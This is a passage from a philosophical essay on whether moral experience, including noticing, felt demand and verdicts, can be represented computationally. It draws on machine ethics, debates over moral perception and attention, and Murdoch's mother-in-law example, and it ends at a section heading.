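# Can moral experience be represented in a computational language?

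## What it would mean to represent moral experience computationally

Moral experience is the noticing, feeling, deliberating and judging through which a person encounters a situation as morally significant. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much of it a computer could reproduce. The question comes from the idea, which Hobbes and Leibniz both held in some form, that thinking is a kind of calculation. It became a research programme around 2000, when the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson started what they called machine ethics. *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson et al., 2021), an interview with the two founders, recounts this history.

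Lawrence Blum's book *Moral Perception and Particularity* (1994) describes a simple scene in which John and Joan are sitting on a subway train. No seats are free, and a woman stands near them holding two full shopping bags. John sees her well enough to say afterwards that she was there, but he pays her no particular attention. Joan is aware that the woman is uncomfortable. Blum considers the difference between people who see such things and people who miss them one of the most important moral differences. As Hutton explains in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* (2023), Blum stipulates that John and Joan differ only in attention, meaning which visible features of the carriage stand out to each of them.

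Suppose that after noticing the woman's discomfort, Joan feels called on to respond to it, which one can call a felt demand. She deliberates: her own stop is six stations away, her knee is sore, and the woman might take the offer as a remark about her age. Her verdict is that she should offer the seat. Whether she then gets up depends on whether the verdict motivates her.

These parts do not always occur together. Joan could notice the discomfort and feel nothing, or conclude that she should stand but remain seated. The strain in the woman's arms is a non-moral fact, and Hutton argues that attending to such facts, however accurately, does not by itself make anyone aware that something is right or wrong. Conversely, John would probably give the same answer as Joan if a friend asked him over dinner whether a healthy passenger should offer a seat to someone struggling with heavy bags, so a questionnaire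 could not distinguish them.

### Computation and representation

In 1936 Alan Turing defined exactly what a step-by-step procedure is. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A finite table determines every step by listing, for each combination of state and symbol, the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. A function *f* is computable if some Turing machine, started with any input *x* on its tape, eventually halts with *f(x)* on the tape. Ordinary computers, including those running neural networks, are equivalent to Turing machines except that their memory is limited.

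The machine handles only symbols, so the train has to get onto the tape somehow. A representation is a state or structure that stands for something and that a process can use in its place. A programmer might write:

```
woman:  standing, bags = 2, discomfort = high
Joan:   seated, knee = sore, stops_left = 6
seats:  free = 0
```

A program could work from this record much as Joan works from the carriage, weighing the discomfort against the knee and printing a verdict. But whoever typed "discomfort = high" had already noticed the discomfort, as Joan did and John failed to do. A program that starts from the record can therefore represent at most deliberation and a verdict. To represent noticing, it would have to start from something like the light and sound that reach a seat in the carriage, and produce the entry about discomfort itself. This is easy to overlook because a written description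 of a moral case nearly always includes what someone has already noticed.

The neuroscientist David Marr, in his book *Vision* (1982), separated three levels at which one can explain any system that processes information. The top level covers what the system computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. In the train example, this might be a function from scenes to verdicts, with "offer the seat" and "stay seated" as the possible values, and an account of why those values suit those scenes. The middle level covers how the system encodes its inputs and outputs and the procedure it uses to get from one to the other. Many procedures could compute the same function. The system could apply a rule about seated people and heavy loads, compare the scene with remembered scenes, or imagine standing with the bags and work from how bad that would be. The bottom level is the physical system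 that carries out the procedure, which could be Joan's nervous system or a chip.

Two systems that agree at one level can differ at the levels below it. They can reach the same verdict on every train scene by different procedures, or run the same procedure in different materials.

### Matching the verdict, matching the process, having the experience

The claim that a computer could represent moral experience can mean three things. The verdict claim is that a computation can match people's moral judgements. The process claim is that it can match how people reach them. The experience claim is that it can contain or produce the experience itself, including the felt demand. The verdict claim concerns Marr's top level and the process claim his middle one. Philosophers disagree about where the experience claim belongs. Some think the right procedure would produce the experience whatever material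 it ran on, and others think the material matters.

The first claim can be true while the third is false. Suppose engineers describe ten thousand train scenes, ask Joan for her verdict on each, and store the pairs in a table. Given any of these descriptions, a computer can find the row and print exactly what Joan said. The process claim is false of this system, because Joan did not look up her verdicts. There is also no reason to think that the table feels the pull of a stranger's discomfort, since a clerk could do the same job with a printed copy. Any finite list of cases and verdicts is computable in this trivial way, so the verdict claim is interesting only for cases that nobody has listed in advance.

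People disagree about how much the missing experience matters. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, James Moor, a philosopher of computing, points out that a chess program plays well without consciousness because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well. He sees no reason why ethical decisions should need more. This is a persuasive defence of the verdict claim, but it is less persuasive for the rest, because a chess move is equally good whoever makes it and for whatever reason, and offering someone a seat may not be like that. If Joan stands up only because an inspector is watching, the woman still gets her seat, but most people would say that Joan's motive makes the act less good.

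A related difficulty is that simulating moral experience is different from having it. Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, compare a program that simulates human moral judgement to a weather model, since both predict likely outputs from given inputs. They distinguish a strong version of the project, which aims to create real mental states such as beliefs and desires in a machine, from a weak version, which aims to reproduce some of the abilities without taking a position on whether any mental states accompany them.

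A simulated storm leaves the computer dry, but a program that simulates a clerk adding up a bill produces a real total. It is therefore useful to ask, for each part of moral experience, whether simulating it would produce the real thing. A verdict looks like addition in this respect, and so, plausibly, does much of deliberation, at least where deliberating means drawing conclusions from reasons. Whether the same is true of the felt demand is an open question, because the answer depends on what consciousness is.

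### Why supervenience makes matching verdicts look possible

Almost all moral philosophers accept some form of supervenience, the thesis that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some other respect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* states it as the principle that nothing moral changes without a change in the natural facts. If Joan should give up her seat on Monday but need not on Tuesday, something else was different on Tuesday. Perhaps the bags were empty, or her knee was worse.

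Write *D(s)* for a complete non-moral description of a situation *s*, and *M(s)* for its moral status. Supervenience then amounts to this:

If *D(s) = D(t)*, then *M(s) = M(t)*.

It follows that there is a function *f* that takes the non-moral facts of a situation and returns its moral status, so that *M(s) = f(D(s))* for every situation *s*. The verdict claim looks so plausible because computers evaluate functions.

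One gap in the argument is that a function can exist without being computable. Each Turing machine is a finite table, so the machines can be numbered, but there are too many functions from whole numbers to "yes" and "no" to number, so most of them have no machine. Supervenience does not guarantee that *f* is computable. This is a problem only if there are infinitely many situations. With a finite number, a large enough table could list every answer, and the difficulty would be the practical one of finding a program of reasonable size that gives the same answers.

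The description is a bigger problem, because *D(s)* has to be complete and no record on a tape is complete. The woman may be getting off at the next station, or she may have a bad back that makes sitting worse than standing, and a record that omits this will be the same for two morally different scenes. Some of what matters lies outside the carriage. Hutton gives the example of a racial dog whistle, a coded message that only some listeners recognise. Nobody can judge a remark containing one without knowing something about social relations and how the language has been changing.

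The step from supervenience to the verdict claim also shifts from moral status (what Joan should do) to moral judgement (what people judge that she should do). People's judgements of the same scene vary with mood, upbringing and tiredness, so a function that predicts them needs inputs describing the person judging as well as the scene. Even a complete *f* might have no pattern that anyone could describe in non-moral terms, a possibility that matters a great deal to philosophers who doubt that rules can capture moral sensitivity.

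### What the representation is supposed to be of

Using the symbol *M(s)* meant assuming that a scene has a moral status that judgements can get right or wrong. Philosophers disagree about this in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether anything makes them true. Frank and Klincewicz argue that an engineer's target depends on which side is right.

Moral realists hold that moral properties exist independently of what anyone thinks. On that view, the ambitious project is to build a machine that detects these properties, which Frank and Klincewicz call a moral microscope. If moral properties have effects, the machine might register some that are too subtle for people to notice. It might also avoid distortions such as scope insensitivity, people's tendency to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. But it would be hard to check that the machine works, because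 people can test it only against their own considered judgements about values, principles and cases. Whenever its output conflicted with those judgements, they would have to use the same faculty it was meant to improve on to decide whether it had discovered something or malfunctioned.

Anti-realists think a machine built like a microscope, to detect moral qualities, would have nothing to detect. On their view, people's beliefs, feelings or attitudes project those qualities onto a neutral world. A machine could then represent only how people judge, flaws included, much as a weather model represents the weather. Suppose Joan judges that she ought to stand and John, looking at the same woman, judges that nobody need bother. A realist will say that at least one of them is wrong and will want the machine to give the correct answer. Someone modelling attitudes will treat both judgements as data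 that a good model should predict. Frank and Klincewicz add that a realist can also model attitudes, because human moral psychology exists whether or not it detects anything real. They also place several positions, such as Christine Korsgaard's constructivism, between realism and anti-realism.

A modeller still has to decide what sort of state a moral judgement is. Cognitivists take it to be primarily a belief, which a program can store as a sentence with a truth value, such as "Joan ought to offer her seat". Non-cognitivists take it to be closer to a desire or an emotion, in which case a stored sentence would represent the wrong thing. Motivational internalists also hold that a person who sincerely judges that she should stand must be moved to do so, at least a little, and externalists deny it. The standard test case is the psychopath, who can tell right from wrong as other people do but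 does not care. Externalists accept that psychopaths make moral judgements, while internalists say that they only appear to. So if internalism is correct, a program with no motives makes no moral judgements, even if it prints all of Joan's verdicts. Frank and Klincewicz consider the combination of cognitivism and externalism the easiest for an engineer to implement, but they concede that this would not make up for being wrong about morality.

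### Kinds of ethical agent, and the case against computable ethics

The Andersons set out to show, among other things, that ethics is "representable and computable". Susan Leigh Anderson tells the interviewers that she believes ethics is computable in principle but is not sure that all thought is, and she gives artistic ideas as a possible exception. The Andersons also do not want to copy human cognition. She thinks people behave unethically too often to serve as a model, and that a machine should do better. Anderson and colleagues describe a method that draws general principles from cases on which people agree and uses those principles to rank the available actions. The Andersons defend a version of the verdict claim in which a machine should match people's better verdicts, and they do not address the experience claim.

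They mark the limit using Moor's distinction between four kinds of ethical agent. Ethical impact agents, the lowest kind, are machines whose actions have good or bad consequences of any sort, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, such as a cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents can identify ethically relevant information in a variety of situations, work out what should be done and resolve conflicts between principles. Full ethical agents can do this too, and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. A carriage that lowers its step automatically for wheelchairs would be an implicit agent, and a system that weighed the woman's bags against Joan's knee would be an explicit one. In *Taking the Intentional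 Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), an earlier version of the article, Moor allowed that an explicit agent might only act as if it had general principles, and that the line between implicit and explicit may in some cases be a matter of degree.

The Andersons and Moor both aim at explicit agents. Moor would test such an agent by asking it to justify its decisions, because people disagree too much about ethics to judge its competence by whether it agrees with human verdicts. The table of Joan's verdicts would fail this test, although the engineers could store her justifications as well.

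In *Do androids dream of being good people?*, Génova and colleagues (2023) offer the most direct opposition, denying that ethics consists in following a code or imitating others' behaviour. They consider two ways of putting ethics into a machine. In the first, programmers write the rules themselves and meet three difficulties. The machine must recognise which beings deserve respect, and no known test does this reliably when things can be disguised. It must also foresee consequences, with no obvious point at which to stop looking. Finally, it must evaluate those consequences, which for a program means turning them into numbers and combining quite different goods, such as a child's pleasure, health and education, using more or less arbitrary coefficients.

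The alternative is to let the machine learn from people's answers to moral questions. Génova and colleagues object that the population may be biased, and that everyone agrees bias is bad whatever the majority thinks, so majority opinion cannot define right and wrong. Choosing whom to ask raises the same problem, because a researcher who excludes sadists from the survey has already applied an ethical standard.

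The second line of argument is stronger. It is a strong objection to treating majority opinion as the measure of what is right, but not to a model that only aims to predict people's judgments. The three difficulties are weaker objections because people face them too. Génova and colleagues say that the whole tradition of ethical thought has not reliably resolved them, and Joan decides about her seat without resolving them. Moor replies in roughly this way, granting that there may be no algorithm that gives the right answer in every situation but asking why a robot could not have an equivalent of whatever procedure people use to reach a good answer.

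Génova and colleagues would deny that people use a procedure. They argue that reason includes working out which problems are worth solving, and that a program is in a way closed to novelty, whereas a good person responds to someone as more than another instance of a case. In their view machine learning does not help, since it too ends in mechanical behaviour according to a code of rules. But "rules" may have two meanings here. In 1950 Turing distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, which a person can know and follow, from laws of behaviour, which describe how a person's body works whether or not the person knows of them. A learned program runs according to laws of behaviour. Perhaps Joan's brain does too, but it does not follow that she is applying a moral code when she looks up and sees the woman with the bags. Génova and colleagues need an argument that laws of behaviour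 are also incompatible with responding to a person as a particular person, and in appealing to novelty they assume this more than they establish it.

They allow that robots can perhaps learn to do the right thing, and they think it important that robots do. But they hold that there is more to ethical life, which has at its core an aspiration to be a good person. The Andersons are not trying to build a full ethical agent and have not claimed to compute that aspiration.

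## Moral perception: noticing what matters in a situation

The explicit ethical agents that the Andersons and Moor want would work from a description of a situation that somebody has to supply, whereas Joan forms her own. Her visual system picks out edges, colours and movement in the carriage, she recognises a woman with two bags and a strained posture, and at some point she becomes aware that the woman's discomfort matters. Philosophers mostly argue about that last step. Joan might literally see that something is bad, or she might infer it from what she sees, so fast that it feels like seeing. Or she might only attend to the right part of the scene and depend on some other capacity to recognise that the discomfort matters.

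A computer that matched Joan's process would need different parts depending on how that process works. If Joan sees badness, the computer needs a detector that goes from images to a moral property. If she infers it, the computer needs only ordinary object recognition and a fast, learned transition from a description to a verdict. If she differs from John in what she attends to, it needs weights that determine which parts of the scene get processed at all.

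### The claim that people see wrongness

In the stock example, from the philosopher Gilbert Harman (1977), someone rounds a corner and sees young hoodlums pour petrol over a cat and set it alight. It is natural to say that the witness sees that this is wrong, without having to work it out, and defenders of moral perception take that description literally. Their thesis, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, is that sensory experience justifies some moral beliefs non-inferentially, meaning that those beliefs do not rest on other beliefs as premises. Moral knowledge would then be justified in the same way as the knowledge that there is a cat on the mat. The thesis would also explain how people who have never done any moral philosophy can know that cruelty is wrong.

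That is a claim about justification. There is also a psychological claim, stated in Väyrynen's *Doubts about Moral Perception* (2017), that moral properties can figure in the contents of perceptual experience. The content of an experience is how it represents the world, so on this view the witness's experience represents the wrongness of the act as well as the shape of the cat. The psychological claim bears directly on whether a computation could match how people reach their judgements. The claim about justification matters more to someone building a moral microscope, who wants its output to be evidence of something.

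Many defenders of moral perception hold both that experience represents moral properties and that it can justify moral beliefs, because they think an experience can immediately justify a belief only if the two have the same content. Sarah McGrath argues instead that perception can justify a moral belief even if experience represents only colours, shapes and the like, provided that training has made the perceptual system track the moral facts reliably, for example by picking up the whimper of a kicked dog. Her version is probably the easiest to turn into a program, since it requires only reliable responses.

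Robert Audi has given the most developed account. Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, starts from the difference between seeing a wrongful act, which a dog can do, and seeing its wrongness. He calls colours, shapes and movements perceptual properties. Wrongness is not one of them, but he thinks it is still perceptible, because people can perceive it by perceiving the act's base properties, which are the properties that make it wrong. He compares this to action. I greet you by raising my hand, but I do not raise my hand by doing something else. Similarly, someone can see wrongdoing by seeing one man slash another man's tyres, provided they know whose car it is and understand, at least roughly, why damaging other people's property matters.

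Nobody has a mental picture of injustice, and Audi does not think a theory of moral perception needs one. Suppose families are queuing for food, one box each, and a smaller family gets a larger box. An onlooker has an impression of injustice that feels connected to the sizes of the boxes. According to Audi, this felt connection joins the moral impression and the ordinary seeing into a single experience. It also disposes the onlooker to believe, without inferring it from any premise, that the distribution is wrong because the boxes are unequal.

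A program built on this account would first identify the base properties, such as the sizes of the boxes and of the families. It would then assign a moral label in response to them and record which properties produced the label. A classifier that only printed "unjust" would leave out the connection the onlooker feels between those properties and the injustice.

Antti Kauppinen (2013), reviewing Audi's book *Moral Perception*, doubts that responding to an act's base properties counts as perceiving its wrongness. Audi's main defence is that if people cannot perceive wrongness because they see only its base, then they cannot perceive anger either, only a red face and shouting. Kauppinen replies that a scowl manifests anger, and a certain arrangement of the face constitutes a smile, but burning a cat neither manifests wrongness nor (on most non-reductive views) constitutes it. The act's features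 ground its wrongness, and people cannot generally see a thing by seeing what grounds it, just as nobody sees that you are angry by looking at a scan of your brain. A reliable connection between the two is not enough for perception either, since a ship reliably leaves a wake but people who see the wake do not thereby see the ship.

This seems right about the word "perceive", but it is a much weaker objection to a computation, since the second stage of the program would do the same job whatever philosophers called it.

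### The causal objection and the "looks" objection

Critics had raised two other objections well before this. Justin McBrayer, who defends moral perception against both, puts the first in a form that Toribio (2024), in *Seeing Wrongness*, repeats:

1. To perceive a property, a person must be in appropriate causal contact with it.
2. People are never in appropriate causal contact with moral properties.
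3. So people cannot perceive moral properties.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McBrayer rejects the second premise separately for three kinds of moral realism. Some realists think moral properties resemble colours. On the usual view of colours as secondary properties, the brownness of a chair does not itself cause anyone's experience, but other properties of the chair do, and people still see that it is brown. Other realists identify moral properties with natural ones, so perceiving them is no more mysterious than perceiving chairs. Non-naturalists are the hard case, because they think moral properties are something beyond the natural facts. McBrayer argues that the causal requirement exists only to rule out beliefs that match the facts by accident. Since the moral facts supervene on the natural ones, anyone in causal contact with the relevant natural facts has a non-accidental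 link to the moral facts too.

The last reply is the weakest because, as Kauppinen argues about brain scans, a non-accidental link to a property may not amount to perceiving it.

For a machine, the objection raises a different problem, which is how to correct the machine's mistakes. A camera needs causal contact only with the flames and the cat, and a classifier can sort scenes correctly without any contact with wrongness. But if wrongness has no effects, nothing it causes can show that the classifier has made a mistake. An engineer can discover that a smoke detector is faulty because smoke has other effects, such as coughing. With the moral classifier, the engineer could correct mistakes only by using people's labels or a theory that someone had already accepted.

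The "looks" objection runs as follows:

1. Perception justifies a moral belief only if the moral property looks some way.
2. Moral properties have no look.
3. So perception justifies no moral beliefs.

McBrayer replies that the argument fails on every reading of "looks" that he considers. He thinks the objector's best reading is the way a thing normally looks. If this means looking the same to everybody, a car has no normal look, because people standing in different places see different shapes. If it means always looking the same to one person, danger has no normal look either. A rattlesnake and a loaded gun look nothing alike, yet people seem justified in believing on sight that each is dangerous. If the objector says that danger has a complicated look that nobody can describe, a defender of moral perception can say the same about wrongness.

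However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that McBrayer leaves out the reading of the objection that the critics probably intend, which concerns what it is like to see something. There is something it is like to see a cat. The objection stands until somebody describes what it is like to see wrongness, as opposed to seeing the cat, the flames and the laughing boys.

An image classifier can learn to recognise pine trees because pine trees resemble one another, but the burning cat, the unequal boxes and the slashed tyres share no obvious visual pattern. The danger example suggests that things in a category don't need to look alike. People group snakes with guns because they know what snakes and guns do, though, and a classifier would need either that knowledge or a person's labels to do the same. Whether a classifier could use labelled cases to classify new ones correctly depends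 on whether moral categories have any describable pattern, which is the question behind the dispute about moral rules.

### Does belief change what people see?

The main positive argument for moral perception is that it best explains why certain pairs of experiences feel different. Susanna Siegel developed this kind of argument, called the phenomenal contrast argument, for non-moral properties. In one of her cases, a viewer behind a screen sees one silhouette bump into another, which then rolls away. In the contrasting case, the second silhouette starts to move whenever the first one does and keeps a steady distance from it. If the two feel different to watch, Siegel argues, the best explanation is that the first experience represents one thing causing another.

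In Väyrynen's moral version, Norma and Alex both witness the burning of the cat. They receive the same input, attend to the same places and share the same moral outlook. The act strikes Norma as bad at once, and she feels revulsion and sympathy. Alex cannot feel that kind of sympathy. He recognises the cat's distress from its cries and movements and knows the moral norms, but he has to figure out that the act is bad. A defender of moral perception says that Norma's perceptual experience represents the badness and Alex's does not.

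An alternative explanation is that Norma and Alex get the same information from their eyes, but Norma has an emotion that Alex lacks. To connect the emotion with perception, defenders of moral perception usually appeal to cognitive penetration, the influence of beliefs, desires or moods on perceptual experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who starts work at a conservation centre and learns from a supervisor to recognise a plant called Queen Anne's lace. After many encounters, she notices the plant at a glance. If her beliefs about the plant have changed how it looks to her, then beliefs about cruelty might similarly change how a scene of cruelty looks.

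In a program, this would mean feeding stored beliefs back into the stages that process the image. Such feedback can do harm. When a man in a hoodie pulls out a phone, someone who believes that everyone in a hoodie carries a knife may see a knife, and the experience will then seem to confirm the belief that produced it. A program with the same feedback would treat its own assumptions as observations.

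David Faraci has objected that, whatever the mechanism, the perceiver must already have some moral knowledge. Norm can learn from Vera's furrowed brow that she is angry only if he knows that furrowed brows go with anger. Likewise, someone who sees a father hugging his child can learn from the sight that something good is happening only if they know that parental affection is good, and Faraci argues that this knowledge cannot ultimately come from perception. Preston Werner answers that the requirement is too strict if it demands knowledge that people can put into words, since people see chairs without being able to state a theory of chairs. He thinks they need information below the level of belief that reliably leads them from one property to another.

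Trained weights in a neural network could perhaps hold that kind of information, but in practice the weights would come from training on examples that people had already judged.

The evidence for cognitive penetration is also poor. The psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed the experiments in 2016 and argued that shifts of attention or flaws in method explain most of the supposed effects. When people learn to recognise something new, neuroscientists find the changes in the perceptual system, whereas a change of belief should show up in the parts of the brain that deal with belief.

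### Väyrynen's alternative: a trained transition in thought

For the sake of argument, Väyrynen grants that beliefs can affect perception and that perception can represent more than shapes and colours. But he thinks another explanation of Norma's experience is better. She sees what the boys are doing, and this, together with her background moral beliefs, leads her by habit to represent it in thought as bad. Training has made this step quick, implicit and closely tied to her emotions, so seeing, thinking and feeling seem like one experience.

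He compares Norma to Marie, a physicist who sees a trail of bubbles in a cloud chamber and says she can just see a proton going by. Marie's response tracks protons reliably, she would not easily have it if no proton were there, and she forms the belief spontaneously. Norma's response to badness has the same three features. But few people would conclude that protons appear in the content of Marie's visual experience. Trained scientific judgement is enough to explain her response, so these features can't show that Norma perceives badness.

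In Väyrynen's second comparison, a winemaker, Greg, tastes various qualities in a wine and classifies it as fine on that basis. A connoisseur, Michael, reports that he can taste both these qualities and the fineness itself. Väyrynen sees no reason to credit Michael with an ability that Greg lacks. On some days Greg's response is more immediate than Michael's, which suggests a difference of degree.

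He also points out that people have moral experiences without perceiving the events. A photograph of a street child living in poverty can strike someone as bad, and so can an imagined hit-and-run or a spoken report of a man pushed off a footbridge. One general capacity that takes input from sight, imagination and testimony would explain all of these experiences. A defender of moral perception needs a special perceptual capacity to explain the cat case and something else to explain the spoken report.

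Defenders reply that moral appearances, like visual illusions, can persist after a person has stopped believing them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Similarly, a utilitarian who has convinced himself that burning the cat was justified may still be unable to stop seeing it as wrong. Väyrynen thinks his own account can allow for this, because the emotional dispositions that drive the transition are slow to change. He adds that people check moral and visual appearances differently. Someone who suspects that a barn is only a painted front goes closer and looks again. People usually check a moral impression as they would a piece of reasoning, by imagining the situation from another point of view or searching for a consideration they have missed.

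This is a good argument, though it depends on a broad notion of inference. Väyrynen allows that inference may include recognising a pattern one cannot articulate, which makes it hard to distinguish a transition in thought from a trained perceptual response. For a computational model, it is more useful to ask whether a single component handles the sight of the cat, a photograph of it and a sentence about it. Väyrynen's account predicts that one does. The model would then need ordinary vision to produce a description and a learned mapping from descriptions to verdicts. Models that learn moral judgements from written examples are trained only on the mapping.

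### Which moral properties could be in view

Suppose that Väyrynen is wrong and people do perceive some moral properties. In *Which Moral Properties Are Eligible for Perceptual Awareness?*, Werner (2019) asks which ones they could be. He starts from Eli Chudnoff's argument that Joan may be aware of the woman's discomfort, but whether she should offer her seat also depends on there being a duty to help that nothing else in the situation defeats, which she can't see. Similarly, someone can see a car next to a fire hydrant but needs to know the law to tell that the car is illegally parked.

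Werner turns the idea into a test. A person's perceptual field is, roughly, the set of objects and properties that affect the senses in the normal way and contribute to what the experience is like. A person is perceptually aware of an instance of a property only if there is no set of facts such that

- the facts lie outside the person's perceptual field,
- the property could have been absent had those facts not obtained, and
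- the experience would have felt exactly the same had those facts been different.

A lamp could be set up to light whenever a cat is lying on a mat a hundred miles away. However reliable the lamp is, someone watching it is not visually aware of the cat, because the cat could leave while the lamp stayed on, and nothing in view would change. Even when the cat's leaving would change what is in view, a person might not be aware of the cat, because they might fail to recognise what is in front of them.

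The wrongness of an act can depend on facts that a bystander cannot see. Suppose that children burning a cat have learned from a reliable source that thousands of people will die unless they do it. Their act may then not be wrong, but a bystander would see exactly the same thing. The badness of the cat's pain is a better candidate for something the bystander can perceive, because no fact outside the bystander's view could remove the pain without changing what the bystander sees. This assumes that people can perceive pain in others, and that the badness of pain depends only on the pain. Philosophers who think that the moral significance of any feature varies with context would reject the second assumption.

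Overall wrongness takes everything into account, whereas badness of this kind is contributory: it counts against an act without settling the matter. Applied to the train, the test gives roughly these results:

| Moral property | Example | Could Joan perceive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory value | The woman's discomfort is bad | Yes, if Joan can perceive discomfort |
| Someone else's contributory reason | John has a reason to offer his seat | Sometimes, depending on how John's abilities affect what Joan sees |
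| Joan's own contributory reason | Joan has a reason to offer her seat | Possibly, if people perceive which actions are open to them |
| Overall verdict | Joan should offer her seat | No |

The third row depends on a minority theory in psychology, J. J. Gibson's view that people perceive possibilities for action directly, so that coffee in a mug looks drinkable. Also, not every kind of badness can be perceived. Werner gives the example of income inequality, where the facts that make it bad extend over a whole city or country, so nobody can take them in by looking.

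If he is right, better cameras and detectors would still not enable a program to reach a verdict. A program might get "discomfort: bad" from an image. But no image shows that there are no further considerations, or none strong enough to matter, and the program would need that information to conclude that Joan should stand.

### Attention and the relevance problem

Some philosophers have given up the idea that experience has moral content and explain the difference between John and Joan by attention alone. In *Attentional Moral Perception*, Vance and Werner (2022) claim that the mechanisms of perceptual attention tend to be sensitive to moral difference-makers, the features that make a moral difference in a given situation. They also claim that changes in these patterns of attention can change people's moral judgements and decisions. Moral difference-makers are usually non-moral features,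 such as a wince, which a person can attend to without representing anything as bad.

They offer this as a less demanding way to understand what philosophers such as John McDowell mean when they describe virtue as a sensitivity to what situations require. It would explain why the woman's discomfort stands out to Joan but not to John, how a person recognises that a situation has a moral side before applying any theory to it, and why some people misread others less often. In *Attunement and Reason*, Wu likewise suggests that many claims about moral perception are really about moral attention.

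On this view, the program needs a weight for each feature of the carriage, *w₁, w₂, ..., wₙ* for features *f₁, f₂, ..., fₙ*, and it passes on only the features with the highest weights. For Joan, the woman's posture has a high weight. John's visual system also registers the woman, but the weight on her posture is too low for her discomfort to affect what he thinks or does.

The relevance problem arises in setting the weights. A scene has indefinitely many features. In the carriage, they include the woman's posture and her bags, but also the colour of her coat, the advertisements, the hum of the motor, the distance between any two passengers and the number of people wearing glasses. Applying a rule such as "help people who are struggling if it requires little sacrifice" first requires identifying who is struggling and how much sacrifice helping would involve. Trying every selection of features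 is infeasible, since even forty features, each kept or dropped, allow more than a trillion combinations.

A fixed list of morally relevant features won't work either because, as Vance and Werner note, any perceptible feature could make a moral difference in the right context. The redness of a light hardly ever matters morally, but it matters a great deal if a driver has just run a red traffic light and hit a pedestrian. The weight on redness therefore has to depend on the rest of the scene, and a program would seem to need to understand the scene before it could select the relevant features. People presumably manage because long experience has given them context-dependent habits of attention that usually work. A trained network could acquire similar habits, including their gaps. If the weights exclude a feature, no rule can make up for the omission, because the rule never receives that feature.

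Toribio argues that the attentional view doesn't explain the important part, which is what drives attention. Goals, interests and past experience can direct it automatically. Someone who has just looked at many pictures of cats, for instance, will tend to take a blurred animal for a cat. Toribio borrows Jessie Munton's idea of a salience structure, an ordering of a person's information by how easily it comes to mind. In a prejudiced person, this ordering gives certain social categories undue prominence, and she proposes that a morally sensitive person's ordering is organised appropriately around moral categories. A computational model would then need both weights on the image and a memory in which some information is easier to retrieve. Two systems could store the same facts about the woman on the train and differ only in whether they retrieved them in time.

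The gap Hutton identified between attending to the facts and being aware that something is wrong also remains. Even perfect weights would only pass the woman's discomfort to the next stage of the program, which would still have to treat it as bad. Hutton thinks that emotions close this gap in people. In a program, Väyrynen's learned transition could close it, at least for producing verdicts. The attentional and inferential views therefore fit together quite well, because a trained transition can determine how the features selected by the weights matter.

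### Testing whether anyone notices

Vance and Werner rely partly on an experiment by the psychologists Ana Gantman and Jay Van Bavel (2014). The experiment presented words at the threshold of perceptual awareness, where people can only sometimes make them out. Toribio reports that participants correctly identified moral words more often than non-moral ones. Gantman and Van Bavel called this the moral pop-out effect, and Vance and Werner take it to show that attention is sensitive to words for moral difference-makers.

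Firestone and Scholl replied in 2015 that the same method produces the same effect for non-moral categories, such as clothing. They attribute it to semantic priming, in which reading one word makes related words easier to recognise. If they are right, the effect comes from memory and would appear for almost any list of words on one theme. This objection is damaging. Even without it, recognising a printed word for a wrong is very different from noticing that a passenger is uncomfortable, because no word identifies the passenger's discomfort.

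The same worry about labels applies to testing machines. Vision-language models, which are trained on images and text, take pixels as input, so a researcher could test them on the step that a typed record skips. But asking a model whether the seated passenger should offer her seat tells it that offering a seat matters, and asking whether anyone looks uncomfortable gives away even more. John would probably pass both tests. A test of noticing would show the photograph, ask only what is going on, and score whether the answer mentions the woman's discomfort. It would also need a control photograph with empty bags and a relaxed posture, to catch a model that reports discomfort everywhere. Comparing the model's answers about the photographs with its answers about written captions would separate failures of noticing from failures of judgement.

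### Looking again at the same facts

Iris Murdoch described a kind of moral perception that even this test would miss. In *The Sovereignty of Good*, a mother-in-law, M, thinks that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, sometimes rude and tiresomely juvenile. M hides this opinion and always behaves beautifully towards D. Then she reflects that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and delightfully youthful rather than immature. Murdoch allows that D may have emigrated or died in the meantime, to make clear that the change happens entirely in M's mind.

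Christopher Cordner, whom Ratajczyk (2023) discusses at length in *Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension*, argues that M's orientation to D changes. He rejects the natural explanation that M pays better attention to detail, because she neither registers more details about D than before nor looks for any. Ratajczyk concludes that moral perception involves not only registering properties such as wrongness but also imagination, through which one explores a particular person and revises one's picture of her. He accepts that such imaginings can also be deluded or do moral harm. This is a real difficulty, since a mother who talked herself into admiring a cruel daughter-in-law would go through much the same process.

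To represent M's change of view, a program would have to process the same record of D twice and describe her first as "undignified" and then as "spontaneous". Changing some of the program's weights between the two passes could easily produce this result. It is harder to explain why the second description is better, since both fit the facts about D. M's conduct would not reveal the change, because she was courteous both before and after it. Her suspicion that she was jealous prompted the change, and no record of D, however detailed, would include that fact about M.

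## Whether moral sensitivity can be stated in rules

Murdoch gives M no rule for deciding that "spontaneous" describes D better than "undignified". John McDowell, who cites Murdoch with approval, thinks that morally mature people are generally in this position. They know what to do, but nobody could write down what they know as a set of principles. Computers run on rules, so whether McDowell's view implies that a computer could not have this knowledge depends on what counts as a rule. This section starts with his argument because he says the most about this question.

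### Kindness as a sensitivity

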